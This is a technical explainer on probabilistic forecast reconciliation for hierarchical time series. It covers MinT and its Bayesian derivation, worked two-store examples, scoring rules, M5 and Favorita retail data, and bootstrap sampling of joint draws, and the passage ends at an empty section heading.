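# Probabilistic hierarchical forecasting: sampling, closed-form formulas and the cost of large hierarchies

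## What is a probabilistic forecast for a hierarchy, and what does it mean to reconcile one?

A hierarchical time series is a set of series in which some are sums of others. Retail sales are the usual example, since the daily sales of individual products add up to a store's sales, and the sales of all stores add up to the company's. Tourism, electricity demand and national accounts have the same structure. Hierarchical forecasting is the task of predicting all the series so that the predictions add up as well. A point forecast gives one number per series, while a probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over the possible future values. For a hierarchy, this has to be a joint distribution over all the series. Reconciliation adjusts forecasts made separately for each series so that they add up.

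The smallest hierarchy has three series: the sales of store A, the sales of store B, and their total, T = A + B. The equation holds for every past day because the total is defined as the sum, but forecasts from three separate models need not satisfy it. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, shows how this happens with simulated sales of three products. One product has an upward trend, one is seasonal, and one fluctuates around a fixed level. Separate models picked up the trend and the seasonality, but both were weak in the total, so the automatic procedure chose a model with a flat forecast for it, which cannot equal the sum of the three product forecasts.

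A forecaster can avoid the conflict by forecasting at only one level. Bottom-up forecasting predicts each product and adds up the results, while top-down forecasting predicts the total and splits it in fixed proportions. In the textbook's example, bottom-up missed the total by an average of 340 units a month and top-down by 206, but top-down did worse than bottom-up on every product. Reconciling all four forecasts gave an error of 220 on the total and the lowest errors on all three products. The example covers one simulated year, so it is weak evidence, though the chapter describes such gains as frequent.

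A retailer needs quantiles as well as means, because stock decisions depend on them. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs 9 and each unsold unit costs 1. The order with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at level 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, the amount that demand stays below nine times in ten. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026), in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, note that the usual summaries fail for slow-selling products, because the mean is typically a fraction of a unit, which nobody can order, and the median is often zero.

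### Notation and point reconciliation

The most detailed series are the bottom series, n_b of them, and their sums are the upper series, n_u of them, so that n = n_b + n_u. If b is the vector of bottom values and u the vector of upper values, then u = Ab, where the aggregation matrix A has a 1 wherever a bottom series belongs to a sum and a 0 elsewhere. (Store A is a series; A on its own is the matrix.) Stacking A on an identity matrix gives the summing matrix S, which produces all the series from the bottom ones: y = Sb. For the two stores, with the total first:

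```
A = [1 1]      S = [1 1]
                   [1 0]
                   [0 1]
```

Many retail datasets are grouped, meaning that the series can be summed along several crossing dimensions. For example, two products in two stores make four bottom series, two store totals, two product totals and a grand total. No single tree contains all five totals, but a matrix A with five rows can represent them, and the word "hierarchy" usually covers this case too. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) writes A as C, while Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, use C for [I −A], which gives zero when it multiplies values that add up.

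Base forecasts are the forecasts before reconciliation. They are written with a hat, as b̂ for the bottom series, û for the upper series and ŷ for all n series together. Forecasts are coherent if they add up as the hierarchy requires, and the incoherence is the difference û − Ab̂. If the base forecasts are 40 for store A, 60 for store B and 85 for the total, the incoherence is 85 − 100 = −15.

Most reconciliation methods are linear and work in two steps. A matrix G, with n_b rows and n columns, combines all the base forecasts into new bottom forecasts, and S then adds these up:

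ỹ = S G ŷ

Whatever G is, the last multiplication makes the result coherent. A G that ignores the forecast of the total gives bottom-up forecasting: 40, 60 and 100. Ordinary least squares, which moves the three forecasts as little as possible in squared distance, uses

```
G = 1/3 × [1  2 -1]
          [1 -1  2]
```

and gives 35 for store A, 55 for store B and 90 for the total. The gap of 15 has gone in equal parts to the three series.

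Forecasters usually also require GS = I, so that reconciliation does not change forecasts that already add up. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) justifies this condition on the grounds that it keeps unbiased base forecasts unbiased. Under the condition, the new bottom forecasts must equal b̂ + K(û − Ab̂), where K is the part of G that multiplies the upper forecasts. The adjustment therefore depends on the base forecasts only through their incoherence, û − Ab̂. *Hierarchical forecasting* makes this point about minimum-trace reconciliation (MinT), the standard method, which chooses G using the covariance matrix W of the base-forecast errors.

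Coherence requires only that forecasts add up, which is a weak requirement. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, consider two stores with expected demands of 40 and 60 and a total that management has set at 85. They list six defensible ways to make the stores add up to that total, all of which pass a check for coherence. The figure for the first store ranges from 27.51 to 51.11. If the six answers are used as stock levels, and shortages in the first store are nine times as costly as leftovers, their expected costs range from 91.11 to 146.98. The most expensive answer is the mean of demand given that the total is 85, which is a reasonable forecast but a poor order when shortages cost so much.

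### Coherent distributions

A predictive distribution can be stored as parameters or as draws. The parameters might be the mean and variance of a Gaussian or the rate of a Poisson distribution. A joint Gaussian for a hierarchy of n series needs n means and an n by n covariance matrix. Each draw is one simulated future containing a value for every series, so N draws form a table with N rows and n columns. Means, intervals and quantiles can be computed from either form. The values in each row of the table must stay together, because shuffling one column leaves that series' own distribution unchanged but destroys its relation to the others.

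A distribution is coherent if it gives probability only to values that add up. If the forecast is a set of draws, each draw must satisfy u = Ab. *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues, 2020) defines a coherent distribution by taking a joint distribution of the bottom series and using S to extend it to the whole hierarchy, so the upper series add no randomness of their own.

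Coherent means do not guarantee a coherent distribution. Suppose the base forecasts for two stores have means of 40 and 60 and standard deviations of 20 and 10, and the forecast for their total has a mean of 100. The standard deviation of the stores' sum is 30 if they are perfectly positively correlated, about 22 if they are independent, and 10 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. No joint distribution of the two stores could therefore give the total a standard deviation of 40, even though the means add up. A standard deviation of 22 is possible, but it does not guarantee coherence either, because drawing the three series separately may give 20 and 70 for the stores and 105 for the total in the same simulated future.

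In a coherent distribution the means add up, but the quantiles of the individual series generally do not, because an extreme day in one store often coincides with an ordinary day in another. In an example with skewed demand distributions for two stores, Hu and Kang find that the stores' 95% quantiles sum to 154.88, while the 95% quantile of total demand is 140.72 if the stores are independent and could be anywhere from 114.01 to 166.41 under other kinds of dependence. The discrepancy grows with the number of series. For Australian tourism, with 76 regions, they computed the national 95% quantile both by adding the regional quantiles and directly from the national distribution. Under bottom-up reconciliation, the two results typically differed by 1.6 times the width of the 90% prediction interval.

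The sum of the quantiles is usually higher than the quantile of the sum, but it can be lower when sales are rare. If two products each independently sell one unit with probability 0.04 and otherwise none, both 95% quantiles are zero, but the 95% quantile of their sum is one. *Forecasting hierarchies* therefore advises against forcing quantiles to add up. The draws should add up, and each series' quantiles can then be calculated from its own draws.

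Reconciling a distribution means turning the base distribution, which is generally incoherent, into a coherent one. Panagiotelis and colleagues extend reconciliation from point forecasts to distributions. They choose a map, such as multiplication by SG, that sends any set of n values to a coherent set. The reconciled probability of a region of coherent values is the base probability of all the points that the map sends into that region. With samples, this means applying the map to each draw from the base distribution, an operation known as projection. The main alternative, conditioning, takes the base distribution given that the series add up.

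### Sources of uncertainty

A reconciled distribution can be wrong in several ways, and methods differ in which ones they address. Even with a perfect model, some uncertainty would remain because future values, such as tomorrow's sales, vary around their expected value. A predictive distribution is primarily meant to describe this noise.

A base distribution can also have the wrong shape. A Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.8 may match the average and spread of a slow-selling product's sales, but it puts 31% of its probability below zero and none on exactly zero, the most common outcome.

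Dependence between series determines how wide the upper distributions should be, as the two stores showed. Treating bottom series as independent when they tend to rise together makes the forecast for the total too narrow. Panagiotelis and colleagues varied shape and dependence separately in simulations of a seven-series hierarchy. They built base distributions either from Gaussians or by resampling past errors, and in each case either series by series or jointly. MinT with a stabilised estimate of W had the lowest energy score (a measure of accuracy defined below) when the base distributions were joint, but weights tuned directly to that score did best when each series was handled separately.

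The covariance matrix W is unknown, so forecasters estimate it from their models' errors on past data, which introduces further error. The number of entries to estimate grows with the square of the number of series. Forecasters often reduce the estimation error with shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariances towards zero. A formula that treats the resulting estimate as exact leaves its uncertainty out of the final distribution.

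The last kind of uncertainty is about how good each base forecast is, and it would remain even if W described past errors perfectly. The model for store B may have a bias that appears only now, or a competitor may have opened next door. In either case, the forecast deserves less trust than its past accuracy would justify. A distribution can express this uncertainty only if the method includes a quantity that represents it, such as an unknown bias or an unknown weight.

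### Scores

Forecasters use scoring rules to compare predictive distributions. A scoring rule takes a forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number. Lower scores are always better here. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower average score than the true distribution.

The log score is −log f(y), the negative logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome y. It penalizes overconfidence severely. Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that it is no longer proper when one forecast is coherent and the other is not. An incoherent forecast can spread its probability in a thin layer around the values that add up, and if the layer is thin enough, its density there exceeds that of the true distribution. This problem does not arise between two coherent forecasts, and scoring the bottom series alone then gives the same ranking as scoring the whole hierarchy.

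The energy score can be computed from draws alone. It is the expected distance between a draw of all the series and the outcome, minus half the expected distance between two independent draws. The subtraction stops a forecaster from improving the score by concentrating all the draws at one point. For a single series, the energy score equals the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Some papers raise the distances to a power. *Hierarchies Everywhere* (2022) uses 1 and Panagiotelis and colleagues use 0.5, so values from different papers may not be comparable. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) warns that the largest series generally dominate the result, so a good energy score for a retail hierarchy may reveal little about single products.

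Pinball loss scores a forecast of a single quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level α, the loss is α(y − q) if the outcome y is at or above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is below. At level 0.95, the loss is 19 times as large when the forecast is one unit too low as when it is one unit too high. *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021) sets out the interval score, which applies to a central prediction interval with coverage 1 − α. The score is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so a miss by one unit adds 20 to the score.

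The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) measures the accuracy of point forecasts only. It divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error that a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, makes on the training data. This puts errors for a store and a single product on a similar scale. Retail studies often divide pinball losses by the same quantity.

### M5 and Favorita

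The large tests use two public retail datasets. One is M5, from the forecasting competition that Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022) describe in *The M5 competition*. It holds 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart. Of these, 30,490 are bottom series, one for each of 3,049 products in each of ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. The 12,350 upper series sum the bottom series by state, store, category, department, item and combinations of these. The data cover 1,941 days from January 2011 to May 2016. Competitors in the uncertainty track had to supply nine quantiles for each series, namely the median and the endpoints of four prediction intervals.

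Favorita contains daily sales from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain with 54 stores, from January 2013 to August 2017. It has about 175,000 bottom series. Zambon and colleagues dropped goods sold by weight and store-item pairs with no sales, which left 161,480 bottom series. With the upper series included, their hierarchy has about 300,000 series. They trained on only 227 days, all from 2017.

Zeros are common in both M5 and Favorita. In *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) classify 73% of the bottom-level M5 series as intermittent, meaning that sales are fairly steady in size but separated by long gaps. They put the figure at 25% for Favorita, which has a more even mix of series types. The share of zeros depends on how zeros are counted. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) counts from each product's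 first sale and reports 60% for M5. The breakdown by series type in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) implies about 68% for M5 and 57% for Favorita.

A zero can mean that the product was unavailable rather than unwanted. Many M5 series begin with zeros because the item was not yet on sale. The Favorita files leave out days without sales. *When, Not How Much* (2026) points out that they also do not record whether the item was in stock, so a missing day may mean that it had run out.

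There is also little data for estimating W at these sizes. For M5, the matrix has about 918 million distinct entries and there are fewer than 2,000 days of sales to estimate them from. For 300,000 Favorita series, it has 45 billion, and the training period is under eight months.

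## When can the reconciled distribution be written down exactly, and what does that formula leave out?

If the n base forecasts are jointly Gaussian, with mean ŷ and covariance matrix W, the reconciled distribution is also Gaussian, and a few matrix operations give its exact mean and covariance without simulation. It is not enough for each forecast to be Gaussian on its own. Exact results are rare outside the jointly Gaussian case. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, describe their multivariate t formula as the only other known solution for reconciliation by conditioning.

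### The minimum-trace formula

The formula comes from point forecasting. Let e = y − ŷ be the errors of the base forecasts, with covariance W. Under the condition GS = I, multiplying by SG leaves the actual values y unchanged, so the errors after reconciliation are

y − ỹ = SG(y − ŷ) = SGe

and their covariance is SGWG'S', where the prime denotes a transpose. The diagonal of this matrix holds the error variances of the n reconciled forecasts, and its trace is their sum. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, derived the G that makes the trace as small as possible:

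G = (S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W⁻¹

This is MinT. It is also the generalized least squares solution to a measurement problem in which the n base forecasts are noisy readings of the n_b bottom values. The reconciled bottom forecasts are the vector b that minimizes

(ŷ − Sb)'W⁻¹(ŷ − Sb)

A forecast with a small error variance gets a large weight in this sum, and two forecasts with highly correlated errors together get little more weight than one would alone.

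A linear map turns one Gaussian into another, so point reconciliation extends easily to Gaussian distributions. Applying SG to the base distribution N(ŷ, W) gives N(SGŷ, SGWG'S'). With MinT's G, the covariance simplifies to SGW, which equals S(S'W⁻¹S)⁻¹S'. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) uses the form SGW.

### The same answer from Bayes' rule

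Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*, reach the same distribution by another route. They begin with a prior distribution for the bottom series, N(b̂, Σ_b), taken from the bottom base forecasts. They then regard the upper base forecasts as noisy observations of the sums, û = Ab + ε, where the noise ε has covariance Σ_u. If this noise is independent of the bottom series, Bayes' rule gives the bottom series a Gaussian distribution with

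mean b̂ + Σ_b A'(Σ_u + AΣ_b A')⁻¹(û − Ab̂)

covariance Σ_b − Σ_b A'(Σ_u + AΣ_b A')⁻¹AΣ_b

and S extends both to the whole hierarchy. The matrix in the inverse, Σ_u + AΣ_b A', is the covariance of the incoherence. If the upper forecasts are very uncertain, it is large and the bottom forecasts hardly move. If Σ_u is zero, the bottom forecasts move until their sums match û exactly. Corani and colleagues point out that the update has the same structure as a step of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

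This version also takes less computation. MinT's usual form inverts two matrices, W, which is n by n, and S'W⁻¹S, which is n_b by n_b. The Bayesian form inverts only one, which is n_u by n_u. For M5, the first two have 42,840 and 30,490 rows, and the third has 12,350. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size, so inverting the 12,350-row matrix takes about a fifteenth of the work of inverting the 30,490-row one. The gain is much smaller for Favorita, where nearly half of the 300,000 series are upper series.

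The two routes agree because they minimize the same expression. The posterior density is the prior density multiplied by the likelihood of the upper forecasts. Apart from a constant, −2 times its logarithm is

(b − b̂)'Σ_b⁻¹(b − b̂) + (û − Ab)'Σ_u⁻¹(û − Ab)

If W is block diagonal with blocks Σ_u and Σ_b, this is MinT's least squares criterion written in two parts. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the b that minimizes the criterion is the posterior mean. The criterion's curvature, S'W⁻¹S, is the inverse of the posterior covariance. Conditioning the base distribution on u = Ab leads to the same expression, so conditioning gives the same answer here as projecting with MinT's G. Projecting with another G generally gives a different answer.

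Independence between the two blocks is a strong assumption. Corani and colleagues note that a special event may lift most series at once, so that bottom values are high when the upper forecasts are too low. They therefore derive a general version that allows covariance between the blocks, and prove that its weights equal those of MinT for any W. The general version still requires inverting only an n_u by n_u matrix.

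### A worked example

Suppose the base forecasts for two stores and their total are A ~ N(10, 4), B ~ N(20, 9) and T ~ N(36, 12), where the second number is the variance, and that their errors are independent. The stores sum to 30, so the incoherence is 36 − 30 = 6, and its variance is 12 + 4 + 9 = 25. Store A absorbs 4/25 of the gap and store B absorbs 9/25:

- A: 10 + 0.16 × 6 = 10.96
- B: 20 + 0.36 × 6 = 22.16
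- T: 10.96 + 22.16 = 33.12

The total has come down by 2.88, which is 12/25 of the gap. Store B moves more than store A because its forecast is less certain. The covariance formula gives

- variance of A: 4 − 4²/25 = 3.36
- variance of B: 9 − 9²/25 = 5.76
- covariance of A and B: 0 − (4 × 9)/25 = −1.44
- variance of T: 3.36 + 5.76 − 2 × 1.44 = 6.24

MinT's own formula provides a check. With the total first, W is diagonal with entries 12, 4 and 9, and

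```
S'W⁻¹S = [1/3   1/12]      its inverse = [ 3.36  -1.44]
         [1/12  7/36]                    [-1.44   5.76]

G = [0.16   0.84  -0.16]
    [0.36  -0.36   0.64]
```

The inverse is the covariance of the two stores, and multiplying G by (36, 10, 20) gives their means, 10.96 and 22.16. We can check the variance of the total separately. The direct forecast, with variance 12, and the sum of the store forecasts, with variance 13, are independent estimates of the total, and combining them optimally gives a variance of (12 × 13)/(12 + 13) = 6.24.

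The stores' errors were independent before reconciliation but now have a negative covariance. This is because the forecast of the total gives information about the sum of the two stores' sales, so if store A sells more than expected, store B has probably sold less. All three intervals are also narrower. The 95% interval for the total went from 29.2 to 42.8 before reconciliation to 28.2 to 38.0 after it.

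In *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework*, Wickramasuriya proves that MinT also minimizes the log score when the base distribution is Gaussian, and that it gives each series a lower log score than ordinary least squares does. The expected log score of a Gaussian forecast with the correct mean and variance is a constant plus half the logarithm of the variance, so a smaller variance gives a lower score. In the example, the error variance of the total is 6.24 with MinT, 6.78 with ordinary least squares and 13 with bottom-up forecasting. For store A, ordinary least squares is slightly worse than no reconciliation, with a variance of 4.11 rather than 4. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) stresses that the guarantee for the log score holds only for jointly Gaussian base forecasts. The guarantee also requires the true W.

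### Does the formula disregard uncertainty?

The closed-form formula uses the uncertainty in the base forecasts through W. In the example, the base variances of 4, 9 and 12 determined both the weights and the final variances, and doubling all three would double every reconciled variance. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2024), in *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation*, object that closed-form estimators of this kind "disregard uncertainty in the underlying forecasts". Taken literally, that is wrong, since the formula they print contains W. Their objection is stronger if read more narrowly, because W describes only one kind of uncertainty and forecasters have to estimate it.

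Carrara and colleagues tested MinT's 95% intervals, computed as if the estimate were exact. On two Australian tourism hierarchies, one with 105 monthly series and one with 84 quarterly series, the intervals contained the outcome between 86% and 91% of the time, depending on the dataset and the length of the training period. On 27 Swiss tourism series, they contained it 83% of the time.

Intervals can be too narrow for several reasons, so these figures alone do not show that the estimate of W is at fault. Carrara and colleagues tested its role more directly by running their Bayesian model once with the single most probable W and once averaging over all plausible values of W, which produces the multivariate t. The version with a single W had the worst probabilistic scores of the variants they tried, although its point forecasts were about as good. In simulations, the difference in width between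 the two versions disappeared as the training period grew. Averaging raised coverage to 91–93% on the Australian data and 88% on the Swiss data, so something besides the estimation of W was still making the intervals too narrow.

### How a poor W affects the mean and the distribution

The mean depends only on the relative sizes of the entries of W, since multiplying W by a constant leaves G unchanged. The variances also depend on the entries' absolute sizes. Errors in the correlations also harm the variances more than the mean. In the example, suppose that the error of the total and the error of the stores' sum have a correlation of 0.8, but the forecaster assumes independence. The reconciled total then has a true error variance of 11.23, compared with 11.20 under the best possible weights, so the wrong W barely reduces the accuracy of the point forecast. But the formula gives a variance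 of 6.24, and the nominal 95% interval contains the outcome only about 86% of the time.

Several choices of W are in common use. The simplest is the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary least squares weights. A diagonal matrix of estimated error variances allows for differences in accuracy between series but ignores correlation. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* lists another diagonal choice, which makes each series' variance proportional to the number of bottom series it sums. The full sample covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more series than past errors, so forecasters usually shrink it to (1 − λ) times the sample matrix plus λ times its diagonal, with λ between 0 and 1.

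Hollyman and colleagues compared three of these choices on 525 series of Australian domestic tourism. They estimated the models on 96 months of data, forecast up to 12 months ahead, and calculated log scores using the closed-form covariance. The table gives their results for the first quarter ahead, for all purposes of travel together. Each figure is a percentage of the result for bottom-up forecasts with a diagonal covariance matrix, so anything below 100 is an improvement. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the point forecasts.

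| Level | RMSE, identity W | RMSE, diagonal W | RMSE, shrunk W | Log score, identity W | Log score, diagonal W | Log score, shrunk W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 85.4 | 88.0 | 85.5 | not meaningful | 187.6 | 101.8 |
| States | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.5 | not meaningful | 147.8 | 110.3 |
| Zones | 95.3 | 94.7 | 93.8 | not meaningful | 129.8 | 111.6 |
| Regions | 96.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 | not meaningful | 115.9 | 109.2 |

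The three point forecasts are nearly equally good and all beat bottom-up, but the log scores are far apart and none beats bottom-up. Only the order of the log scores is informative, because changing the units of measurement adds a constant to every log score and so changes the percentage differences between them.

The identity matrix fails because Hollyman and colleagues used it in the variance formula as well as in the weights, which assumes that every base forecast has an error variance of exactly one. In the two-store example, this gives sensible means of 12, 22 and 34, but all three series have a variance of 2/3, whether sales are in single units or in thousands. The diagonal matrix has realistic variances, but it probably has the same problem as in the correlation example, repeated across eight levels. It treats the forecasts for the country, the states, the zones and the regions as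 independent evidence about national tourism, although a surprise such as a poor holiday season would affect them all. This would explain why its log score is worst at the top of the hierarchy.

In Hollyman and colleagues' results, MinT with a shrunk W has worse log scores at every level and horizon than bottom-up forecasting with a diagonal covariance matrix. These scores do not support their statement that the method "generally improves" distributional as well as point accuracy. Their clearest evidence on W comes from two bottom-up forecasts with identical means. Replacing the diagonal covariance matrix of the bottom series with a shrunk one lowered the national log score to 94.9. The whole gain came from the covariance matrix, and there was no gain at the regional level.

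Hollyman and colleagues also remark that Wickramasuriya, using an updated version of the tourism data, found a better log score for ordinary least squares and larger gains from the shrunk W than they did. That study also left out the noisy bottom level and used 120 months for estimation instead of 96, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Hollyman and colleagues conclude only that clearly wrong approximations of W should be avoided in the variance formula, and their results justify this.

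A forecaster can also keep the simple weights and use a better W for the spread. The formula SGWG'S' holds for any G with GS = I, and in the two-store example it gives the total a variance of 6.78 under ordinary least squares weights, instead of 2/3. The R package in *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026) lets users set the two matrices separately, but they are the same by default. In the function for hierarchies that also add up over time, that default is ordinary least squares, so users who want meaningful intervals need to change it.

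A more detailed W is not always better. Corani and colleagues simulated a hierarchy with four bottom series and compared the version with independent blocks against the general one. With 50 observations and base forecasts from ARIMA, a standard family of time series models, the independent version had the lower (better) energy score, 9.4 against 9.5. With 1,000 observations, the general version scored lower, 8.7 against 8.8. On a tourism hierarchy of 555 series, the general version was clearly better, 2,412 against 2,547.

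### Longer horizons

Forecasting next quarter requires the covariance of errors made a quarter ahead, written W_h for horizon h. This is difficult to estimate because the data contain fewer such errors and they are noisier. Forecasters usually assume W_h = k_h W_1, where W_1 is the covariance of one-step errors and k_h is a constant for each horizon. The constant cancels out of G, so it does not affect the means, but it multiplies every variance. If k_4 is 4, the total in the example still has a mean of 33.12 four steps ahead, but its variance is 24.96 and its interval is twice as wide as at one step.

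Many applications set k_h to 1. Corani and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on the choice, tried both k_h = 1 and k_h = h, which makes the variance grow with the horizon. On Australian infant mortality counts, k_h = h improved all the methods. They write that a constant variance did better on tourism, but in their table this is true only of bottom-up forecasting. With k_h = h, the general Bayesian version improved from 2,412 to 2,380 for ARIMA base forecasts and from 2,404 to 2,354 for exponential smoothing.

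Even the best constant may be inadequate, because using one assumes that all variances and covariances grow at the same rate as the forecast horizon lengthens. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* describes this assumption as potentially too restrictive. A stable seasonal series may be almost as predictable a year ahead as a month ahead, while the errors for a drifting series accumulate. The right weights then change with the horizon.

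Hollyman and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that the errors usually come from the data used to fit the models. A model with too many parameters fits those data closely, so its errors there are small and MinT gives it too much weight. The small errors also make its predictive variance too low. Relationships between series may also change, yet forecasters commonly hold one estimate of W fixed over the whole forecast period. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) addresses this by minimizing the worst-case error over a set of plausible values for W⁻¹.

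### Large incoherence and non-Gaussian shapes

The Gaussian covariance formula depends on W and the structure of the hierarchy but not on the base forecasts, so the intervals have the same width whether those forecasts nearly agree or differ widely. If the forecast of the total in the example had been 60 instead of 36, the incoherence would be 30, or six times its standard deviation of 5. That should practically never happen if W is right, and a forecaster would suspect that one of the models had failed. The formula moves the total to 45.6 but leaves its variance at 6.24. The new 95% interval, 40.7 to 50.5, contains neither the original forecast of 60 nor the stores' sum of 30.

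MinT never widens an interval relative to the base forecast, provided that W is the covariance in both the weights and the base distribution. The Bayesian formula shows this for the bottom series, because it starts from Σ_b and subtracts a matrix whose diagonal cannot be negative. Carrara and colleagues credit the general result to *Properties of the reconciled distributions for Gaussian and count forecasts* (Zambon, Agosto and colleagues, 2023). They also simulated a three-series hierarchy 10,000 times with deliberately misspecified models and 12 training observations. MinT's intervals were on average 10% narrower than the base intervals for the total and 5% narrower for the two bottom series. Narrowing is correct when W is the true covariance, because the forecasts then contain extra information about each other, but it is harmful when their disagreement is a sign that W is wrong.

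The formula also leaves out the shape of the distribution. If the base distribution is not Gaussian, projection still gives the mean SGŷ and the covariance SGWG'S', because a linear map transforms means and covariances in the same way for any distribution. But the mean and covariance no longer determine the quantiles. Under conditioning, the MinT formula may get the mean and covariance wrong as well, which matters most for small counts. Without a suitable formula for the shape, the forecaster can draw from the base distribution and reconcile the draws.

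## How do simulated draws carry base-forecast uncertainty into reconciled forecasts?

Projection applies to each draw the same linear map that reconciles a point forecast. The forecaster draws a vector of n values from the incoherent base distribution, multiplies it by SG, stores the result, and repeats this N times with the same matrix. Take again the two stores with base forecasts N(10, 4) and N(20, 9), and N(36, 12) for their total. MinT moves store A by 0.16 times the incoherence, store B by 0.36 times and the total by −0.48 times. Three draws might look like this:

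| Base draw (A, B, T) | Incoherence | Reconciled draw (A, B, T) |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 17, 39 | 10 | 13.60, 20.60, 34.20 |
| 8, 24, 33 | 1 | 8.16, 24.36, 32.52 |
| 9, 22, 29 | −2 | 8.68, 21.28, 29.96 |

Reconciliation corrects each draw in proportion to its incoherence, so every reconciled draw adds up. Over many draws, the total has a mean of 33.12 and a variance of 6.24, as in the exact formula. Simulation adds some noise. With 1,000 draws, the upper end of the 95% interval for the total has a standard error of about 0.2, which is small compared with the interval's half-width of 4.9. Simulation also works for base distributions that have no formula.

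In the 2023 version of their paper, Panagiotelis and colleagues prove that the mapped draws are draws from the reconciled distribution. This follows almost directly from their definition of that distribution, in which the probability of a region of coherent values is the base probability of all the points that the map sends there. A mapped draw lands in the region exactly when the original draw was one of those points, so the two probabilities are equal. The argument does not require Gaussian distributions, independent series or even a linear map. Girolimetto and colleagues, who extend the theorem to hierarchies that also add up over time, note that it separates generating the draws from reconciling them.

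The dependence between base errors therefore affects both the choice of the map and the draws, and its effect on the draws is often more important. When the forecaster in the earlier example wrongly assumed independence, the formula gave a variance for the total that was far too small. Draws with the right correlation would have given the correct variance of 11.23, even when passed through the same imperfect map. But every draw uses the same map, so the results do not reflect uncertainty about its weights.

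### Joint draws from past errors

The simplest source of joint draws is a Gaussian distribution with mean ŷ and an estimated covariance matrix. The main alternative is the residual bootstrap, which reuses past errors and so avoids assuming a shape:

1. Fit a model to each series and keep its residuals, the errors it made on past data.
2. Pick a past date at random and take the residuals of all n series on that date.
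3. Feed these into the models as the shocks of the next period, and continue with newly picked dates until each series has a simulated path to the end of the forecast horizon.
4. Multiply the n simulated values for each future period by SG.

Using the same date for every series in a draw keeps the dependence between series. If a storm closed all the shops one day, their residuals for that day are all low, and the bootstrap draws them together whenever it picks that day. The expected product of two series' resampled errors is the average product of their residuals over the past dates, which equals their sample covariance if the residuals average zero. If the forecaster picked a separate date for each series, the expected product would be the product of the two mean residuals, which is close to zero. The map would still make every draw add up, but the dependence between the series' errors would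 be lost.

Drawing residuals from single dates loses any dependence from one period to the next, which matters when the hierarchy includes sums over time. Girolimetto and colleagues therefore resample whole blocks. They pick a past year at random and take that year's residuals for every series at every frequency, which also preserves the dependence between the errors of the monthly, quarterly and annual models.

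They compared this bootstrap with Gaussian draws in two experiments, using 1,000 draws in each. The first used 95 quarterly series from Australia's national accounts, which build up GDP from both income and expenditure, along with their half-yearly and annual sums. The base forecasts came from ARIMA models and 91 starting dates. The second used 525 monthly tourism series, summed over periods of up to a year, with exponential smoothing models and 85 starting dates. The table shows the results for one of the better maps in each experiment, averaged over all frequencies. Scores are relative to the unreconciled bootstrap forecasts, and lower is better.

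| Data and score | Bootstrap, base | Bootstrap, reconciled | Gaussian, base | Gaussian, reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, CRPS | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.968 | 0.896 |
| GDP, energy score | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.960 | 0.864 |
| Tourism, CRPS | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.956 |
| Tourism, energy score | 1.000 | 1.047 | 0.956 | 0.904 |

For GDP, reconciliation improved the CRPS by about 7% with either kind of draw. The gain was largest for annual forecasts, where the bootstrap score fell to 0.860, and almost zero for quarterly ones, at 0.984. The Gaussian draws were better both before and after reconciliation, but they had a slight advantage because their covariance matrix came from extra residuals, obtained by letting the year start in any quarter. Without these, the reconciled Gaussian score was 0.911, so the extra residuals account for half of their lead after reconciliation.

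The tourism results are less favourable to the bootstrap. Compared with no reconciliation, five of the six maps worsened its energy score, whereas all six improved that of the Gaussian draws. For the monthly forecasts, however, the reconciled bootstrap had a slightly better CRPS than the Gaussian draws, 0.949 against 0.955.

Girolimetto and colleagues attribute the bootstrap's weakness to the small number of residuals. The first GDP training period lasted ten years, so a method that resamples whole years had only ten blocks to draw from, and 1,000 draws could contain no more than ten different one-year futures. A Gaussian distribution fitted to the same errors can produce values between and beyond them. The experiments are therefore evidence of how the bootstrap performs on short records. A daily retail series with years of data would provide many more dates to sample.

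### Arranging draws made separately

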